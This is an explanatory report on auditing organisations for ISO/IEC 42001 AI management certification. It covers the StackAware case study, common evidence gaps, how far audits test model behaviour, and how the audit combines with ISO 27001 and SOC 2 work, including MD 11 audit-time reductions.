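According to Schellman's 2025 case study, StackAware kept its policies and risks in structured databases that an outsider would struggle to read. After a gap assessment exposed this problem, the company found ways to export the information as ordinary documents. It shared the evidence with the auditors in Google Drive folders with restricted access.

A week before the main work of Stage 2, StackAware asked Schellman to review the evidence. Zuby Alikhan, who led the audit, wrote questions in the comments, and StackAware's founder, Walter Haydock, answered them there. If a question needed a demonstration or a longer discussion, Alikhan saved it for the meetings. This left more meeting time for seeing how things worked, though it depended on the client preparing early.

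According to the case study, Schellman also helped StackAware work out how to structure its risk register. Haydock describes working with the firm on a way to present the risks and impact assessments when there were few established examples to copy. The help was harmless if Schellman only explained what an auditor needed to see, but designing the register would have been consulting. The account is promotional and too vague to show which happened.

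StackAware continued its assessments after certification. When Google added new tools to its Workspace software, StackAware began assessing their risks and impacts. An auditor could check that a client keeps its assessments up to date by comparing their dates with the dates of significant changes.

### Common gaps

In its June 2026 guide, Schellman identifies three areas where clients' evidence often falls short. It gives no figures for how often, so the list is best read as one auditor's experience.

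To demonstrate human oversight, an organisation needs more than a policy that promises it. Auditors want logs of reviewed decisions, records of escalations and overrides, and proof that staff have been trained to review the AI's decisions. Schellman says this is the first evidence an auditor will request from organisations that use other companies' AI. It is separate from the event logs that control A.6.2.8 calls for, which record what the system did rather than how people responded. An employer might have a log of every ranking the hiring tool produced and still be unable to show that a recruiter had questioned any of them.

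**Data.** Providers often cannot produce a documented analysis of bias or a data lineage, which is a record of a dataset's origin, each change made to it and its use in training. The standard directly supports auditors' requests for lineage, because control A.7.5 requires a process for recording provenance. It supports requests for a bias analysis less directly. Control A.7.4 requires the organisation to set and meet quality requirements for its data, and the guidance in Annex B adds that it should consider how bias affects performance and fairness. Lineage is hard to reconstruct after training, particularly if the people who collected the data have left, so a provider does better to record it from the start.

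In supplier contracts, Schellman's auditors look for a right to audit the supplier, a deadline for reporting incidents, and terms for leaving the contract or getting data back. Users' contracts often lack all three. Control A.10.3 requires a process to make sure that the use of suppliers' products and services fits the organisation's approach to responsible AI, but it doesn't specify any contract terms.

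This difference matters to small companies. StackAware could not persuade OpenAI to provide a separate system, and a company of similar size would probably also fail to get a right to audit. It could record the missing right as a risk, then accept it or reduce it, perhaps by limiting the data it sends. Judged against the standard, a missing audit right is a reason for the auditor to examine how the client manages the supplier, but it is not automatically a nonconformity.

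### Does the audit test the AI itself?

BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* describes ISO/IEC 42001 auditing as a "do you have a governance process in place" exercise, and argues that most current AI assurance work is about something else. BABL AI is an AI audit firm and a competitor of Schellman, but its description is largely accurate. The records might be in perfect order while the hiring tool still treats older applicants unfairly.

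The standard deals with model behaviour indirectly. Control A.6.2.4 requires the organisation to define how it will test its AI system and specify criteria for using those tests. Under Annex B, the organisation should evaluate the system against its documented criteria, which can include acceptable error rates. If the hiring company set a maximum error rate of 5%, measured 9% and released the tool without addressing the difference, an auditor would have strong grounds for a finding. If it had set the limit at 10%, the same result would pass. The auditor could question whether that limit made sense given the risk assessment, but could not impose a stricter one. The auditor also would not normally run a better test to find out whether the company's was too easy.

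Schellman states in its February 2025 answers to common questions that the standard does not specifically mandate penetration tests or red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. It adds that vulnerabilities belong in the client's risk management, and that Annex A requires the client to assess them before deployment and while the system is running. This slightly overstates the requirement, because clients select their controls, but a company that builds AI would struggle to justify excluding both testing and monitoring. Manimbo gives red teaming as an example of a check to consider in the impact assessment. The auditors may therefore read a red team's report, but the client decides whether to commission one.

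Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that AI assurance needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance, controls and evidence. Neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. Desai also warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. The article discloses that Schellman sells this kind of assurance.

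In September 2026, Desai wrote on Schellman's blog about a call from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for independent evaluators to have deeper access to AI companies and their models. The evaluators would test whether safety measures work. Anthropic already had its certificate from Schellman, so Amodei was asking for something that certification had not supplied.

AIUC-1, a standard that combines governance requirements with technical testing, is one attempt to supply it for AI agents. Desai says a new offering that includes AIUC-1 certification, with quarterly tests, is a promising step. In October 2026, Manimbo wrote on Schellman's blog that ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 serve different purposes and that companies building or deploying AI probably need more than one framework. This advice suits Schellman, which sells several kinds of assessment, but in giving it Manimbo also accepts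 BABL AI's main point that a company that wants independent evidence of how its model behaves has to arrange for technical testing as well.

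## How is the audit combined with ISO 27001 and SOC 2 work?

A company that follows ISO 27001 runs an information security management system (ISMS), which protects data and computer systems through measures such as access control, encryption and network security.

An ISMS and an AIMS have the same structure. In its February 2025 answers to common questions, Schellman points out that ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 both put their requirements in Clauses 4 to 10 and add an annex of controls. The certificates also follow the same three-year cycle. A company with an ISMS already knows how to set a scope, assess risks, audit itself and report to top management, and it can extend those processes to AI.

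Schellman confirms in its April 2025 guide that ISO 27001 is not a prerequisite for ISO/IEC 42001. A company without ISO 27001 has to build the processes the two standards share from scratch. It can also expect some questions about security, because ISO/IEC 42006, in the text that NABCB reproduces, requires Stage 1 auditors to understand the client's information security policy and objectives.

### What the two systems can share

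Manimbo and Sigman write that a company can often modify its existing risk process, internal audits and management reviews instead of creating new ones. They also suggest turning an existing security or privacy committee into a council that also oversees AI risks, with AI staff added where needed. The table shows how much of the existing work a company can reuse.

| Process | What the company can reuse | What it must add for AI |
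|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The steps and the risk register | AI risks, and criteria for accepting them |
| Impact assessment | Little, though privacy work may help | An assessment of effects on people and society |
| Internal audit | The schedule and reporting method | Tests against ISO/IEC 42001, by someone who understands AI |
| Management review | The meeting | AI objectives and the performance of the AIMS |
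| Document control | The system for approving and storing documents | The AI policy and an SoA for AI |
| Controls | Policies such as secure development | Controls on matters such as data provenance and information for users |

A company can reuse its ISO 27001 risk assessment method for ISO/IEC 42001 more easily than it can reuse the results. Advisera's *How to integrate ISO 42001 and ISO 27001* explains that ISO 27001 focuses on protecting information, while ISO/IEC 42001 focuses on protecting individuals and society from improper use of AI. Suppose an AI customer-service assistant wrongly tells customers that they cannot have a refund. A security team might rate the problem as trivial because no attacker got in and no data leaked, even though the customers lost money.

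### How to plan a combined audit

Schellman's April 2025 guide recommends aligning the ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 27001 audit cycles. The company in the earlier cost example receives its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in April 2027. If its ISO 27001 certificate dates from April 2026, Schellman could carry out the first ISO 27001 surveillance audit alongside Stage 2 of the AI audit in March 2027. Both certificates would then need an audit each spring.

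The full audits would still fall in different years, because the ISO 27001 certificate expires in 2029 and the AI certificate in 2030. The company could schedule both for the same year by renewing the AI certificate a year early, but it would then have a full audit sooner than it needed one.

Combining the audits is simplest when one firm does both. Schellman advises clients with several certifications to consider using such a firm, though it has a commercial interest in this advice because it offers several itself. The advice also has a practical basis, because ISO/IEC 42006 (*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification*, 2025) forbids a certification body from outsourcing ISO/IEC 42001 certification work. The firm that holds the ISO 27001 contract therefore cannot subcontract the AI part.

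Manimbo and Sigman recommend organising audit interviews by person rather than by control. The company lists the control owners, managers and other people involved in each system, and looks for names that appear more than once. An auditor might then ask the head of engineering about security reviews and AI testing in one meeting. Auditors who worked through each list of controls separately could call the same person back several times to answer nearly the same question.

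In a combined audit, a long discussion of security can leave too little time for AI. ISO/IEC 42006 allows combined audits only if they still meet every requirement for certifying the AIMS and combining them does not lower the audit's quality. The audit report must also make the elements important to the AIMS easy to identify.

Manimbo and Sigman do not discuss how to connect the two SoAs, but cross-references are a sensible way to do it. For secure development, the AI SoA could cite the policy that the company already lists in its ISO 27001 SoA, so the company would not have to write a second one. Each reference should explain what the measure does for AI, because measures with similar names can have different purposes. For example, a log of server sign-ins helps with security but cannot replace the AI system's own event log.

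ISO/IEC 42006 lets a certification body accept combined documentation if the AIMS and its connections to the other management systems are clear. Two linked SoAs are probably easier to maintain than one merged document, because the AI certificate refers to a specific SoA version and every change to a security control would create a new version of a merged SoA.

### One meeting and one risk register

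Suppose the company's risk committee meets in February 2027. The committee used to consist of the heads of security and privacy, but now also includes the assistant's product manager and the head of customer support. Each entry in the company's risk register now also names the people who could be harmed, links to any relevant impact assessment and lists the standards concerned.

The committee discusses three risks. The minutes and the register give auditors for both standards evidence that the company identifies risks, rates them, assigns owners and involves management. They do not prove that any of the controls work, so the auditors have further tests to do:

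| Risk | Test for ISO 27001 | Test for ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals a laptop that holds customer records | Did the company encrypt the laptop, and can it cut off access? | None, unless the laptop also holds data or tools for the assistant |
| A customer tricks the assistant into revealing another customer's records | Can the assistant reach only the records it needs? | Does the impact assessment cover this harm, and did the company test for it before release? |
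| The assistant gives worse answers to people writing in a second language | Probably none, because the fault does not expose information | Did the company measure the difference, compare it with its own criteria and act on the result? |

One auditor qualified in both standards could do all these tests. The International Accreditation Forum's mandatory document MD 11 (IAF, 2023) sets rules for such audits. The firm may write one report or two, but each finding in a joint report must be traceable to the standard it concerns.

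Under MD 11, the certification body must consider whether a nonconformity against one standard affects compliance with the other. If the shared risk committee had not met for a year, the company could receive findings against both standards. A failure to test the assistant in a second language would probably affect only ISO/IEC 42001 compliance. When a certification body suspends one certificate, it must also investigate the effect on the other.

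### How SOC 2 differs

American software and cloud companies often use SOC 2 to show customers that they look after data properly. An accounting firm examines the company's controls against the Trust Services Criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The firm then gives its opinion in a report rather than issuing a certificate. Schellman's April 2025 guide confusingly calls SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 "certifiable standards" just before explaining that SOC 2 is an attestation. Schellman can do both attestation and certification work because it is both an accounting firm and a certification body.

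According to EY, another accounting firm, auditors can test a control once and use the result for both ISO 27001 certification and a SOC 2 report, provided the scopes overlap. The teams and timing must also align. A SOC 2 report on how controls operated covers a period, often several months or a year. The SOC 2 auditor may therefore be able to use an access review that the ISO auditor examined in March, but would still need evidence from the rest of the period.

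SOC 2 has no specific requirements for AI governance. A company can include AI controls where they fit the existing criteria, or ask for what Schellman calls a "SOC 2+" report, which adds controls from an AI framework. According to Schellman's February 2025 answers, these added controls can go into section four of the report, which contains the firm's tests of whether controls operate effectively, and Schellman's opinion then covers them.

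This gives a reader detail that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lacks. For example, a bank thinking of buying the customer-service assistant might read in section four that the company tests every new version for accuracy before release, that the auditor checked five releases, and that one had no test results. In an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, the same lapse might lead only to a minor nonconformity, which would leave the certificate unchanged.

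The certificate covers more than a SOC 2+ report because it requires the company to satisfy all of Clauses 4 to 10, including the impact assessment, internal audit, management review and correction of failures. A SOC 2+ report covers only the AI controls that the company chose to add, so the bank might read about accuracy testing but learn nothing about whether the company had considered harm to the public. The certificate also remains subject to surveillance and suspension, whereas a SOC 2 report describes a past period. Adding ISO/IEC 42001's controls to a SOC 2+ report does not produce an ISO certificate, because the auditor's opinion would not establish that the whole AIMS meets the standard.

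### How much work does combining save?

On the download page for a white paper, Schellman tells companies with ISO 27001 certificates that much of the cultural and operational foundation for ISO/IEC 42001 is already in place. It also promises to show readers how existing ISO work can help them "move faster". Manimbo and Sigman mention savings of time and effort. These claims are vague and include no figures, and Schellman is not known to have reported any measured savings.

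ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certification bodies to consider whether an audit is combined when they set its length, but gives no percentage for the adjustment. Under MD 11, the certification body calculates the time for each standard separately, adds the results, and then adjusts the total. It may reduce the total by up to 20%, or increase it because a combined audit can be more complex than a single one.

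The size of the cut depends on two percentages. The first is the level of integration, which the certification body estimates from how far the client uses the same documents, internal audits, management reviews, objectives and processes for both standards. It must confirm this level in Stage 1 and check later that it has not changed. The second measures the auditors' qualifications. For an audit of two standards, MD 11's formula gives the share of auditors qualified in both, so a team of two with one such auditor scores 50%.

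Suppose the assistant company has 150 employees, 100 of whom work on AI, and this time seeks both certificates at once. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, which attributes its figures to ISO/IEC 42006, gives eight auditor days for a provider of that size, or 16 if the company held several roles. An example from European Accreditation allows 13 days for the information security audit of a company with 150 staff. The total for the assistant company is therefore 21 days before any other adjustments.

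| Level of integration | Auditors qualified in both standards | Reduction | Days left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Two of two | 20% | 16.8 |
| 90% | One of two | 10% | 18.9 |
| 50% | Two of two | 10% | 18.9 |
| 30% | Two of two | 5% | About 20 |
| 10% | Two of two | None | 21 |

At best, a combined audit saves 4.2 days. At the $3,750 a day used in the earlier cost example, that would be worth $15,750 if Schellman charged the same rate for both standards and passed on the whole saving. A company that adds ISO/IEC 42001 during an ISO 27001 surveillance year would save less. If the surveillance audit took four days, the two audits would total 12 days before any reduction, and the largest possible reduction would be 2.4 days.

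MD 11 attributes these savings to a single opening meeting, closing meeting and report, simpler logistics, and joint testing of common elements such as document control. It still requires auditors to cover every applicable requirement of each standard. TÜV NORD's *Can you have one audit for multiple ISO standards?* gives the same 20% limit and reserves the reduction for systems that are "genuinely integrated", so two systems that only share an audit date would not qualify.

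The MD 11 adjustment appears to conflict with ISO/IEC 42006, which does not allow a certification body to reduce the audit time calculated under its Annex A. Most likely, the rule applies only to the calculation for the AI audit, and MD 11 then adjusts the combined time for both audits. NABCB, India's accreditation board, applies both documents to AIMS certification, so it evidently considers them compatible. European Accreditation, discussing an earlier edition of MD 11, also placed the integration adjustment after the others. However, Annex A in ISO's final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 has its own section on departures from the baseline time, which may set a tighter limit.

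MD 11 probably applies to Schellman too. ANSI's *What Are the IAF Mandatory Documents 1, 5 and 11?* says that accreditation bodies must use these documents and that MD 11 tends to apply to many programmes, though it does not mention ISO/IEC 42001. A client can ask Schellman how it calculated the audit time, since MD 11 requires the firm to record the starting total and justify any change.

The client's own staff could save more time than the auditors, because the 20% limit applies only to audit time. They might maintain one risk register and prepare for one management review, instead of two of each. SOC 2 work can also reduce duplicated requests for evidence, but it does not count towards the MD 11 reduction, which covers only management system standards. The savings are likely to be greatest for a company with a mature ISMS and a few bought-in AI tools. A company that trains its own models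 would still have to do most of the work on data, testing and impact assessment.
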